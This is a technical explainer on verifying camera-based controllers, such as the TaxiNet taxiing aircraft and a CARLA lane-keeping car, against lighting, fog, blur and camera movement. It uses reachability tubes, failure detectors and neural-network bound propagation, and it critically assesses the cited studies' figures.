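The camera affects the equation only through $\hat\pi(x, e^*)$, the command that results from the image at state $x$. This command has no formula, so Chakraborty and Bansal use a level-set solver, a program that stores $V$ on a grid of states and works backwards from time $T$ in small steps. The solver estimates the slopes of $V$ from neighbouring grid values, so it needs the command only at the grid states.

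The TaxiNet grid covers sideways positions from −11 to 11 m, distances along the runway from 100 to 250 m, and headings from −28 to 28 degrees. With 101 values on each axis, it has 1,030,301 states, spaced 22 cm, 1.5 m and 0.56 degrees apart. X-Plane renders the view from each state, the network estimates the position and heading from that view, and the steering law turns the estimates into a command. The solver uses the resulting table of about a million commands. It can reuse the table at every time step because the view from a given state stays the same as long as $e$ does. Changing the time of day or the weather changes $e$, so it requires a new table.

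An aircraft that starts at 240 m, near the grid's far end, leaves the grid after two seconds, so the solver has to extrapolate the values beyond the edge.

### The morning tube and the night tube

Chakraborty and Bansal computed one tube for the morning, one for 9 pm and one for the same aircraft with perfect perception. The perfect-perception tube lies entirely inside the morning tube. The difference between the two is due to perception, and much of it lies along both edges of the runway. To find out why, they mapped the network's error at 160 m. The error was unusually large where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway is then in the image.

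The tube is larger on the right because the camera is mounted on the right wing, so testing only starting states in the left half would have made the system look safer than it is.

The first sign that the network mistakes the side strip for the centreline was an unusually large bulge in the morning tube at 110 m, for starts on the right of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from a state inside the bulge and looked at the images along the way. The aircraft was following the strip, and covering the strip in the images confirmed the cause.

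The night tube did not have the bulge. But at 190 m, where the network fails to locate the centreline in the dark, the night tube included starting states near the left edge that were safe in the morning.

Neither tube therefore contains the other, and approval for both times of day means ruling out every start that lies in either.

### How much time the tube saves

Chakraborty and Bansal report that the whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. They estimate that simulating a run from each state would have taken 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per run. However, they put the number of starting points at about 100,000, which would take only about 7 days. Simulating a run from each of the 1,030,301 grid states would take 71.5 days, so the figure of 100,000 is probably a mistake and the estimate of 67.5 days is roughly right. The follow-up by Chakraborty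 and colleagues gives a similar estimate of about 70 days for a million runs.

The grid method saves computation by rendering only one image per state. Simulated runs render a new image at every step, so runs that pass through nearly the same place render nearly the same image again. The grid method needs about 23 milliseconds of computation per state, and the equation links the states into runs.

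However, few engineers would simulate a run from every grid state. Chakraborty and Bansal also tried random search, which needed 145 simulations on average to find the side-strip failure once. At 6 seconds each, these take about 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the tube, so random search is the quicker way to show that the system can fail. The tube is worth computing when the engineer wants to know the extent of each failure region or compare conditions at each starting state.

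The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of state variables. In a second experiment, Chakraborty and Bansal analysed a wheeled robot that navigates an office building by camera. Its state has five variables, and even with only 21 to 51 values for each, the grid had about 24 million states. The computation took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Simulating every starting state would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. The robot drove into one wall as if it were open floor, and it chose a better route when the researchers recoloured that wall to match another.

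Each environment variable multiplies the number of tubes to compute. Gupta and colleagues computed twelve on the TaxiNet grid, one for each combination of time (9 am or 9 pm), sky (clear or overcast) and runway (three in total). At 6.5 hours per tube, that would take more than three days. Combining ten hours of the day with ten fog densities would take 27 days for a single runway.

### Making the conditions an input

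Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network $V_\theta(x, e, t)$ that takes the state, the conditions and the time and returns the value. They call the resulting unsafe set a neural reachable tube. The training method comes from *DeepReach* (2020), by Bansal and Tomlin, and needs no finished tubes as examples. It picks random states, conditions and times, works out the network's value and slopes there, and measures how far they are from satisfying the variational inequality. For one sample the loss is

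$$\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \nabla_x V_\theta \cdot f\big(x,\hat\pi(x,e)\big),\ l(x) - V_\theta\Big\}\Big| \;+\; \lambda\,\big|V_\theta(x,e,T) - l(x)\big|.$$

The first part is zero when the value satisfies the equation. The second part is zero when the value at the final time equals the signed distance, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (Chakraborty and colleagues print the first part without the absolute value. Training could then lower the loss without limit by making that part very negative, so they presumably meant the version with it, as Borquez and colleagues have it.)

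The hour and the cloud cover in $e$ stay constant during a run, so the loss contains no derivative with respect to $e$. Including them therefore makes the equation no harder to solve, but the simulator still has to supply commands for every condition.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained one value network per runway to cover all six combinations of time of day and sky conditions, with a time horizon of 10 seconds. Each network was small, with three layers of 512 neurons. They used about a million samples, and the computation took about 15 hours, including two hours of training. They estimated that the same computation on a grid would take about 19 hours.

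The gap between 15 and 19 hours is modest, and the comparison depends on how fine the grid is. Six tubes on the earlier grid would take 39 hours at 6.5 hours each, so the 19-hour grid was either coarser or quicker to render. The neural samples were also sparser. If the million samples cover all six conditions, each condition gets about 170,000, equivalent to a grid with 55 values per axis instead of 101. The network's advantage should grow with the number of variables, because each added variable multiplies the size of the grid, whereas the network only has to be large enough to represent the shape of the value function.

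At Grant County, the neural tubes matched the earlier grid results on the asymmetry, the side strip and the faint centreline at night. The evening tube looked much like the morning one, even though the aircraft's shadow falls across the picture in the evening. Fremont and colleagues found that the shadow ruined performance on clear afternoons, but they tested Boeing's own network against a 1.5 m limit. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a later network and counted only departures from the runway, so a drift of a few metres counted as a failure only in the earlier tests.

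Cloud cover had even less effect, and the morning tubes for clear and overcast skies were nearly the same. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to how the system prepares its images. An averaging filter shrinks each picture before it reaches the network, which keeps features such as lane markings and reduces differences in colour. Pictures taken under the two skies look clearly different at full size but alike once shrunk. This explanation is plausible, although they did not test it by removing the filter. It also applies only to conditions that mainly change colour and brightness. Dense fog would wash out the markings themselves, which averaging can't restore.

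### Errors in a learned tube

A grid solver's errors shrink fairly predictably as the grid gets finer, but a trained network's errors are harder to predict. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under some technical assumptions, the learned value approaches the true one everywhere if the loss goes to zero. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that the number of samples needed to locate the edge of the unsafe set accurately grows with the complexity of the system. Accuracy matters most at this edge, because a small error there can cause an unsafe starting state to be classified as safe, or the reverse.

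In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that the direction of the error also matters. A learned value that is too low only rules out a safe start unnecessarily, while one that is too high makes an unsafe start look safe. The DeepReach loss penalises both errors equally, so overestimates can be as common as underestimates. Givens and colleagues instead train the network to err on the low side by a chosen margin. On four simulated systems without cameras, including a pair of aircraft avoiding each other and a quadrotor drone, their method mislabelled fewer unsafe states as safe and led to fewer collisions than either DeepReach or a more recent variant.

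They also show how to correct a network after training. Suppose its learned value never exceeds $l(x)$, equals $l(x)$ at the final time, and violates the equation in the dangerous direction by at most $\delta$ anywhere. The learned value is then at most $\delta T$ too high. With $\delta = 0.05$ m/s and $T = 10$ s, the error is at most 0.5 m, so treating every start with a learned value of 0.5 m or less as unsafe catches all the truly unsafe ones. But the bound $\delta$ has to hold everywhere, and checking finitely many points gives only a probabilistic estimate of it.

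A camera makes this correction harder, because the equation contains the command and the engineer knows the command only where the simulator has rendered an image. A safety margin could in principle cover the error between these samples, since Givens and colleagues prove that a margin of $\varepsilon$ in the equation tolerates an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the Hamiltonian. If, for example, the value changes by at most 0.3 m per degree of heading, and the true turning rate between samples differs from the assumed one by at most 1 degree per second, the margin has to be 0.3 m/s. Over 10 seconds, this can lower the computed value by up to 3 m, a large part of a runway that is only 10 m wide on each side. The engineer would still have to justify the limit of 1 degree per second.

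### The worst condition at every instant

The neural tube assumes that $e$ stays constant during the run. If the conditions may change at every instant, the equation has to allow for the worst one each time, and the Hamiltonian becomes

$$H = \min_{e \in E}\ \nabla V \cdot f\big(x, \hat\pi(x,e)\big).$$

For TaxiNet this is easier than it looks. Only the turning rate depends on the image, so

$$H = v\sin\theta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_x} + v\cos\theta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_y} + \min_{e \in E}\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}\,\hat\pi(x,e)\Big).$$

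The worst condition is the one that gives the smallest command where the value rises with the heading, and the largest command where the value falls. With the six conditions of Chakraborty and colleagues, the engineer would render six images per state, as for six separate tubes, and then solve the equation once using only the largest and smallest commands.

The resulting tube contains all six constant-condition tubes and usually other states as well. For example, an aircraft might pass the side strip safely at night and the stretch around 190 m safely in the morning, but the worst case combines daylight at the strip with darkness 80 m further on. The aircraft covers that distance in 16 seconds, so with a long enough time horizon its starting state may count as unsafe because the calculation lets daylight turn to darkness in that time, which doesn't happen at a real airport. The tube also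 no longer shows which condition causes a failure, although this was the most useful result of comparing morning with night.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, take the same kind of minimum over errors in the position estimate instead of over the weather. The system acts on $\hat x = x + w$, where the error $w$ can take any value within stated limits and can change at every instant. One case study is the same taxiing aircraft. The minimum can be computed exactly for its simple steering law, because the most extreme commands occur at the most extreme errors. If the position can be wrong by up to 1 m and the heading by up to 2 degrees, the steering angle is off by at most $0.74 + 0.88 = 1.62$ degrees either way.

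When a neural network chooses the command, Lin and colleagues compute limits on its output and let the command take any value between them. This can only lower the Hamiltonian, so the tube may be too large but never too small. The method doesn't require rendering, but the limits on $w$ must cover every error that fog, darkness or a painted strip could cause.

### Turning the tubes into a failure detector

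An on-board monitor could look up the aircraft's state in a tube and take over when the value gets close to zero, but it would have to get that state from the camera, and the estimate may be wrong. Paudel and Borquez show that applying an ordinary tube to an estimated state is unsound, since the true state may already be inside the tube when the estimate is still outside. They add the current uncertainty to the state and enlarge the unsafe set accordingly, which nearly eliminated collisions in simulation. This method requires an estimator that outputs an accurate measure of its uncertainty, and TaxiNet's network outputs none.

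Gupta and colleagues instead trained a second network to recognise dangerous images directly. A program picks a random state and condition, renders the image, and labels it a failure if the state lies in the tube of unsafe starting states for that condition. This requires no hand labelling, and the label reflects where the aircraft ends up, not just how wrong the estimate is.

Chakraborty and colleagues later repeated this with neural tubes. They trained the detector on 240,000 morning and night images from three airports: Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. They then tested it in the evening at those airports and at two new ones, Newark and San Francisco. The detector's recall is the share of failure images that it flags, and its accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly.

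The detector gives each image a failure score between 0 and 1 and flags images that score at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues chose a lower threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method based on ranks. They score failure images that the detector has not trained on and set the threshold so that it catches the required share. With 999 such images and a target of 99.5%, the threshold is the 995th-highest score. A new failure image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking, and in 995 of them it scores at least as high as the threshold. With their own data, the threshold was 0.019, so the detector flags some images that it rates as almost certainly safe.

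The table gives the results for a clear evening, in percent.

| Airport | Recall, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Recall, calibrated | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 90.5 |
| Atlanta | 99.4 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| Eielson | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Newark (new) | 95.3 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 89.0 |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.4 | 84.8 | 99.9 | 72.3 |

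Calibration raised average recall across both sky conditions and all five airports from 98.0% to 99.2%, and lowered average accuracy from 94.3% to 89.8%. Recall remained below the 99.5% target in several cases, including Grant County under an overcast sky, where it was 98.3%.

Calibration doesn't guarantee 99.5% recall in these tests, because the ranking argument holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Those were taken at the three training airports in the morning and at night. An evening image has different light, and an image from Newark shows a different runway, so the places in the ranking may not be equally likely. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and tried recalibrating with images from the test conditions. Average recall rose to about 99.5%, but accuracy fell to 87.3%. Recalibration also requires labelled failures from the new conditions,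 and the labels come from a tube, so the engineer would have to compute one for each new airport and time of day before relying on the guarantee there.

The guarantee also applies to single images, whereas safety depends on whole runs. A missed image does little harm if the detector flags the next one, but consecutive images look alike, so misses may come in long stretches. The labels also come from a learned tube, so if an unsafe start is wrongly labelled safe, the detector is trained to make the same mistake.

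San Francisco is the weak spot. Recall there was nearly perfect after calibration, so almost all the errors were false alarms, and they made up close to 28% of all images on a clear evening. An aircraft using this detector would often react to danger that wasn't there. The earlier detector by Gupta and colleagues had the opposite problem, with a recall of only about 90% at San Francisco and an accuracy of about 90%. (The two detectors learned from different tubes, so the comparison is rough.)

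Elsewhere the detector learned to flag views close to the runway's edge and views containing the misleading markings. On some runways it flagged a view by day but correctly passed the same view at night, when lamps along the centreline help TaxiNet find its position. Its mistakes clustered near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can lead to opposite outcomes. It also did badly on a test runway with yellow lines, which confuse TaxiNet, because none of the training runways had such lines.

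Detectors that monitor only the vision network did worse. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and treated disagreement among them as a warning. The five confidently agreed on a wrong answer in some failing states, and they disagreed in the middle of the state space, where the aircraft was safe. Another method flags images that would change the network's internal numbers in a way the training images did not. This method came closer to the true tube but still misrepresented the failures, mainly in the left half of the state space.

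### What to do after a warning

In the simplest response, the aircraft reduces its speed by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image, and TaxiNet resumes normal control when a safe image arrives. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this shrank the unsafe set from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. With the earlier detector, Gupta and colleagues had reduced it to 18.24%, a reduction of 29%. The detector lowered the system's processing rate from 33 images a second to 25, which is still fast enough for taxiing.

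The 42% may partly reflect the analysis ending after 10 seconds. At 25 images a second, constant warnings reduce the speed by 0.25 m/s every second, so an aircraft at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. It is still rolling at 2.5 m/s when the analysis ends, so some of the starts that dropped out of the tube may be ones from which the aircraft leaves the runway a little later.

The equations of motion also exaggerate the benefit of slowing down. They treat the turning rate as independent of speed, so a slower aircraft turns more sharply for every metre it travels. In the wheeled model of Katz and colleagues, the turning rate is proportional to speed, so a slower aircraft would follow the same path as a fast one, and slowing down would save it only if it stopped before the edge.

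The 42% reduction in unsafe starts is also calculated with every start weighted equally. An aircraft in service spends most of its time near the centreline with its nose roughly straight, so accidents wouldn't necessarily fall by the same percentage.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried switching to satellite positioning whenever the detector gives a warning. They simulated satellite positioning by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 1, to the true position and heading. The tube again became much smaller. Darkness and painted lines don't affect satellite positioning, but switching to it helps only if the detector gives a warning when there is danger.

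The remaining option is to repair the network. Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images from Grant County, taken from the clear morning and night tubes, to TaxiNet's training set. They had to repeat these images to give them enough influence alongside the originals. Retraining reduced the volume of the tube by 20%. In Atlanta, which had supplied none of the new images, the network's estimates were 10% more accurate over 125 random runs. But the retrained network did worse than the original in part of the Atlanta state space, and some runs failed where another runway joins from the right. A retrained network needs a new tube, because the old one was computed from the original network's commands.

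### Between the samples

The TaxiNet tubes are approximations, although Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can provide guarantees when the equations are known. The simulator supplies the command only at sampled states, and nothing limits how the network's output varies in the 22 cm between grid positions. The method assumes that the output varies smoothly there, but Julian and colleagues found that tiny changes in an image can steer a similar network off course. Halving all three grid spacings would show whether the tube changes much, but it would take eight times as many images, or about 52 hours for each condition. A quicker check is to simulate runs from random starts just outside the tube and see whether any fail.

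Much of the diagnosis is also manual. The computation marks the region where the aircraft fails, but people noticed the odd bulge at 110 m, looked through the images, suspected the strip and thought of covering it. This is manageable with two tubes, but a hundred conditions and five runways would produce 500, and someone would have to decide which to look at first. The detector can pick out dangerous images automatically, but its warnings don't show what caused them.

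The environment is sampled most sparsely. The six conditions combine three times of day with two kinds of sky, so they omit noon, dawn, fog, rain and any variation in camera settings. The neural value function will return a number for an hour between morning and evening, but its training included no images from that hour. A shadow that crosses the centreline only around 2 pm would not appear in any of the six conditions.

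## Proving a limit over a continuous range of conditions

Finer sampling still leaves gaps between tested conditions. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that even a million test angles between 0 and 90 degrees could miss an error between two neighbouring angles. To rule out such errors, an engineer has to analyse the network itself. Bound propagation does this by using the trained weights to calculate, layer by layer, bounds on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. If those bounds lie within a safe limit, the limit holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

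The engineer first has to describe the set of images in a form that a program can propagate through a network. For weather, most of the difficulty is in writing that description.

### From pixel changes to physical parameters

The usual set is a ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most some radius. A ball models fog poorly because its pixels can vary independently. In the earlier example of a white line on tarmac, 50 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, the fog raises the tarmac's brightness from 0.2 to 0.72, so a ball that includes the foggy picture needs a radius of at least 0.52. Within that ball, the line, at 0.6 in clear air, may drop to 0.08 while the tarmac beside it rises to 0.72. The ball therefore also contains pictures in which the line has vanished, turned black or moved two metres to the left. No steering network should give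 the same command for all of these, so the proof fails even if the network handles fog correctly.

Real fog changes all the pixels together. Once the scene and the fog's own brightness are fixed, a single number, the density, determines the whole image. The engineer can therefore use density as the input, adding layers in front of the network that turn it into an image. The engineer then verifies the combined network, which has one input instead of thousands.

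Mohapatra and colleagues did this for brightness $b$ and contrast $c$, which change a pixel $x$ to

$$x' = \min\big(\max(y, 0),\, 1\big), \qquad y = (1+c)\,x + b.$$

Most verifiers handle the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$, the usual source of nonlinearity in image networks. The extra layer can be written with this function as $x' = \text{ReLU}(y) - \text{ReLU}(y-1)$, so existing tools can handle it.

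For one classifier of small colour photographs, a uniform pixel ball certified an average lightness change of only 0.00043 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same network, allowing a different radius for each pixel raised this to 0.001, the added layer raised it to 0.047, and dividing the lightness range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A grid search found wrong answers at 0.263 on average, so little room remained for improvement.

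Brightness is easier to encode for verification than contrast. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds brightness as a single extra input neuron, which works for any photograph and combines easily with pixel noise. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, and verifiers typically support only linear operations, so the contrast check needs a separate network for each photograph and has no immediate way to include noise.

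### Bound propagation with one ReLU

Suppose a tiny steering network has one pixel and one ReLU. The pixel has the value 0.3 in the original image, and a change of light can raise it by $b$, anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The resulting change in steering, in degrees, is

$$u = 5b - 10h, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.2).$$

The steering doesn't change at $b = 0$ or at $b = 0.4$, where both terms equal 2 and cancel. Halfway between, it moves by 1 degree, which is within this example's safe limit of 1.5 degrees. An engineer who tests only the two ends would miss this change and conclude that the light has no effect.

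The crudest way to bound $u$ is to bound its two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 2, so $u$ lies between −2 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit. This bound is loose because both terms depend on the same $b$ and so cannot vary independently.

Linear bounds keep that connection. Over the full range of $b$, the ReLU's output lies between two straight lines,

$$0 \le h \le 0.5\,b.$$

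Putting the lines into the formula for $u$ gives

$$5b - 10\,(0.5\,b) \;\le\; u \;\le\; 5b,$$

so $u$ lies between 0 and 2. The lower end is now exact, but the upper end is still above 1.5.

Cutting the range of $b$ into three equal pieces finishes the proof. In the lowest piece the ReLU is always off, so $u = 5b$, and in the highest piece it is always on, so $u = 2 - 5b$. Both formulas are exact, and $u$ is at most 0.67 in these two pieces. Only the middle piece, from 0.133 to 0.267, still needs the two lines, and there $u \le 5b \le 1.33$. The steering therefore stays within 1.5 degrees for every value of $b$ in the range. A cut at exactly 0.2 would have given the true maximum of 1.

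In a real network the program repeats this for thousands of ReLUs, and every ReLU that might be on or off adds some slack. Narrower pieces leave fewer ReLUs undecided. The basic algorithm, CROWN, picks the lines by a fixed rule. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts their slopes. In the example, the lower line $h \ge 0.5\,(b - 0.2)$ would give the exact maximum without any cutting. The tool α,β-CROWN combines adjustable lines with branching, which splits an undecided ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in the field's annual contest that year.

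Splitting the parameter range works best with few parameters, since each one multiplies the number of pieces. Strongly nonlinear changes need many more pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that rotated pictures would need about 40,000, and made the calculation feasible by using the same straight-line bounds for neighbouring pieces. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the average certified rotation rose from 0.6 to 46 degrees, while a grid search found failures at 51 degrees on average.

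A single verification pass that covers a set of images provably covers every average of those images. This is useful when the averages are plausible pictures. With large rotations, however, an average of a digit and its rotated copies may look like a different digit, in which case no single pass can certify the whole range.

### Blur and camera movement

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a small grid of weights called a kernel describes the average. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a kernel $K(z) = B + zA$ that leaves the image sharp at $z = 0$ and blurs it fully at $z = 1$. For a three-pixel diagonal streak, the centre weight falls from 1 to 1/3 while two neighbours rise from 0 to 1/3. Averaging is linear, so the blurred image is

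$$I * K(z) = I * B + z\,(I * A),$$

where $*$ means applying the kernel to the image $I$. The verifier again has one input.

One test of this method used ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million weights, and 50 small photographs. With a three-pixel streak along one axis of the image, the verifier proved that the network's answer stayed the same at every strength from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 50 photographs. With a nine-pixel streak, it proved this for 19. No run timed out, and in the remaining cases the verifier produced an image that the network got wrong. An older method that allowed every kernel of a given size certified none of the photographs, even for three-pixel kernels.

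However, the variable $z$ controls the strength of the blur rather than the length of the streak. Halfway to a nine-pixel blur, the centre weight is 0.56 and the other eight are 0.06 each, which looks like a sharp picture with a faint ghost over it. A shorter exposure would instead give a shorter streak with equal weights. Brückner and Lomuscio ran lengths of 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels separately, so their proofs cover those lengths at full strength but not the lengths or angles in between.

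Some lenses need a more complicated formula. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, the sensor manufacturer's blur function has four parameters and contains operations that verifiers don't support. The researchers trained a small network to approximate the function and placed it in front of the detector. They judge the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise, but the proof applies to the approximation rather than the manufacturer's function.

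Blur and noise often occur together because a camera at dusk uses a long exposure and a high gain. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* combines blur-like distortion with independent pixel noise. Over 14,340 test problems, it found substantially more failures on networks that earlier methods had rated highly robust. Separate certificates for blur and noise are therefore a poor substitute for a joint one.

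Camera movement is harder still, because a pixel's brightness can change steeply when an edge in the scene moves across it. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) start from a homography, the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. For any camera angle, the homography gives the point in the original picture that lands on a given pixel, and interpolating between neighbouring pixels gives the brightness at that point. The pixel's brightness is therefore a function of the angle over the range.

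The method fits straight lines above and below this curve at sampled angles. The curve could still cross the lines between samples, so the method uses the steepest slope the curve can have to bound how far it could cross, then shifts the lines by that amount. The verifier uses the shifted lines for all the pixels.

When camera pitch could take any value from 0 to 5 degrees, the networks' answers provably stayed the same for 5% of handwritten digits, 10% of small photographs and none of the traffic signs. Across all the movements tried, 178 traffic-sign runs ran out of time. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, which had not been trained to withstand camera movement. They certified it on 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of 1 degree. A bracket error of that size made a point 30 m away seem 22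 m away in the earlier example. A missing certificate does not prove that a network fails, because the lines for different pixels allow combinations of pixel values that no camera angle produces.

The formula generally assumes a flat scene, such as a sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. A camera that turns about its own centre is an exception, because turning doesn't change which objects hide which. The formula may therefore cover a slipped bracket even in a cluttered street, but not a change in mounting height. Scenes with depth also require information about their three-dimensional shape. The MetaRoom benchmark, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), provides this through dense scans of rooms, but its problems only cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller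 than any bracket can prevent.

Randomized smoothing scales better. It averages a network's answers over many randomly altered copies of the image. *TSS* (2020) used it to certify classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against several such image changes. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, which is less accurate on unaltered images, and it holds only with high probability.

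### From one frame to the edge of the lane

Most of these certificates concern a label, but a robot's safety depends on its commands. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) therefore bounds actions instead of labels. Even a tight limit on the steering angle for each image does not determine where the vehicle goes, because that also depends on how long an error lasts. A car at 20 mph with its steering 2 degrees off for a fifth of a second moves about 2 cm sideways. If the error lasts 1.85 seconds, the car moves about 1.6 m sideways, enough to leave its lane.

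Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, connect the two for simulated driving in CARLA. Their car is a Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 mph, and a network steers it from a single front camera. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves

$$\frac{3.500 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668\ \text{m}$$

on either side. A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ turns the car steadily off course, so the sideways drift grows with the square of the time $T$:

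$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

Here $v = 8.94$ m/s is the speed and $L = 3.005$ m is the distance between the axles. Setting $y$ to 0.668 m and $T$ to 1.85 s gives a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the network's 70-degree steering limit.

The time $T$ is how long an error persists before the car recovers or leaves its lane, and the tolerance depends heavily on it. With $T = 1$ s, the tolerance would be 2.9 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues fitted $T = 1.85$ s on a highway route, using the steering error at which laps began to fail, and used the same value for a second route on an arterial road with tighter corners. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of $T$ whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The arterial road is still the fairer test because it was not used to fit $T$.

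The tolerance is also generous because it allows fog to account for the whole 0.668 m (2.19 ft), even though one of the arterial networks is already off by 1.37 ft in clear weather.

### Paired pictures and four networks

For each position on the route, the simulator renders a clear image and an image in fog, at night or under a low sun, from exactly the same camera pose. The set to verify is the straight line between the two:

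$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The researchers had first tried a fog formula based on Koschmieder's law. It reproduced CARLA's foggy road well, with an $R^2$ of 0.848, meaning that it accounted for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they dropped it. A good match in pixels evidently doesn't guarantee a good match in steering. (The comparison was with CARLA's fog, which is also a model, so it doesn't show which of the two is closer to real fog.)

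They also rejected a dataset that pairs real photographs taken in bad and clear weather, because the two photographs in each pair come from separate drives and differ in viewpoint as well as weather. They left out rain because CARLA draws it at random, and a straight line between two pictures can't represent that randomness.

Each route had two networks, one trained only on clear images and one on all four conditions. The four networks are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, because larger ones are harder to verify. The researchers trained each one to imitate a larger network, which they did not verify.

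Ghalan and colleagues split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and use CROWN to bound how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. They do this at one position in every eight control steps. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. They then average the deviations over the whole lap and certify the network if the average stays within 0.0120 for every choice of $s$, even when $s$ changes between positions.

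The table compares the driven laps with these verdicts. It leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Network and road | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, highway | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Mixed-trained, highway | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
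| Clear-trained, arterial | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Mixed-trained, arterial | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

The verdicts match the driving in ten of twelve cases. That is encouraging for a calculation that doesn't simulate the car's motion, but the averaging weakens what "certified" means. The arterial lap has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart, so the average covers about three and a half minutes, while the tolerance is for an error lasting 1.85 seconds. If fog raised the steering error to ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and had no effect elsewhere, the car would probably leave the lane there, yet the average would be only 15% of the tolerance. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another.

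Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst single frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds would fit their formula better, but it would need images at closer intervals. The certified arterial network strayed 2.19 ft under a low sun, which is the full deviation allowed.

The images also come from fixed positions along the route. Once the car drifts, its camera captures views that the calculation may not include. A full safety proof would need steering bounds at every position and heading the car could reach. A reachability calculation could then combine those bounds with the car's motion.

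### The evidence for failures between captured conditions

On the highway, no single strength $s$ was worse than the full condition, but on the arterial road some intermediate strengths were. There, the clear-trained network's average steering error in full fog was 0.69 of the tolerance, so a check of the captured images alone would have passed it, but at $s = 0.41$ the error reached 1.01 times the tolerance. Under a low sun, the error was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at $s = 0.60$.

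Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the network left the lane in both conditions. But the failed laps were driven at full strength ($s = 1$), where the calculated error was within the tolerance, so a larger error at $s = 0.41$ can't have caused them to fail. The average seems to have missed the cause of those failures, and the verdict was right because of a different problem. The fog peak is also weak evidence, since setting $T$ to 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s would bring it back under the limit.

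The low-sun peak is much clearer and shows that the network's response can be worst partway between two captured images. Nobody has driven the car at that strength, so it is unknown whether it would leave the lane. Ghalan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and plan driving tests. They could render both images at every step and feed the blend to the network while it drives.

The two mismatches in the table come from the time model. For the mixed-trained network on the arterial road, no single strength of fog or darkness exceeds the tolerance. The error reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night only if the strength changes from position to position so that all the errors are in the same direction. Real fog doesn't vary like this every 14 m. To test constant fog, an engineer could take each of the 16 pieces of the range of $s$ and add up its bounds over all 133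 positions.

The criterion used by Ghalan and colleagues is an average, so the worst combination of strengths consists of the worst strength at each position. With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, 1,330 runs of the network on blended images would find that combination without any driving. Their point that trying every combination would take $10^{133}$ drives therefore overstates the advantage of the proof. Bound propagation does add coverage of the strengths between those ten.

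### Half a fog

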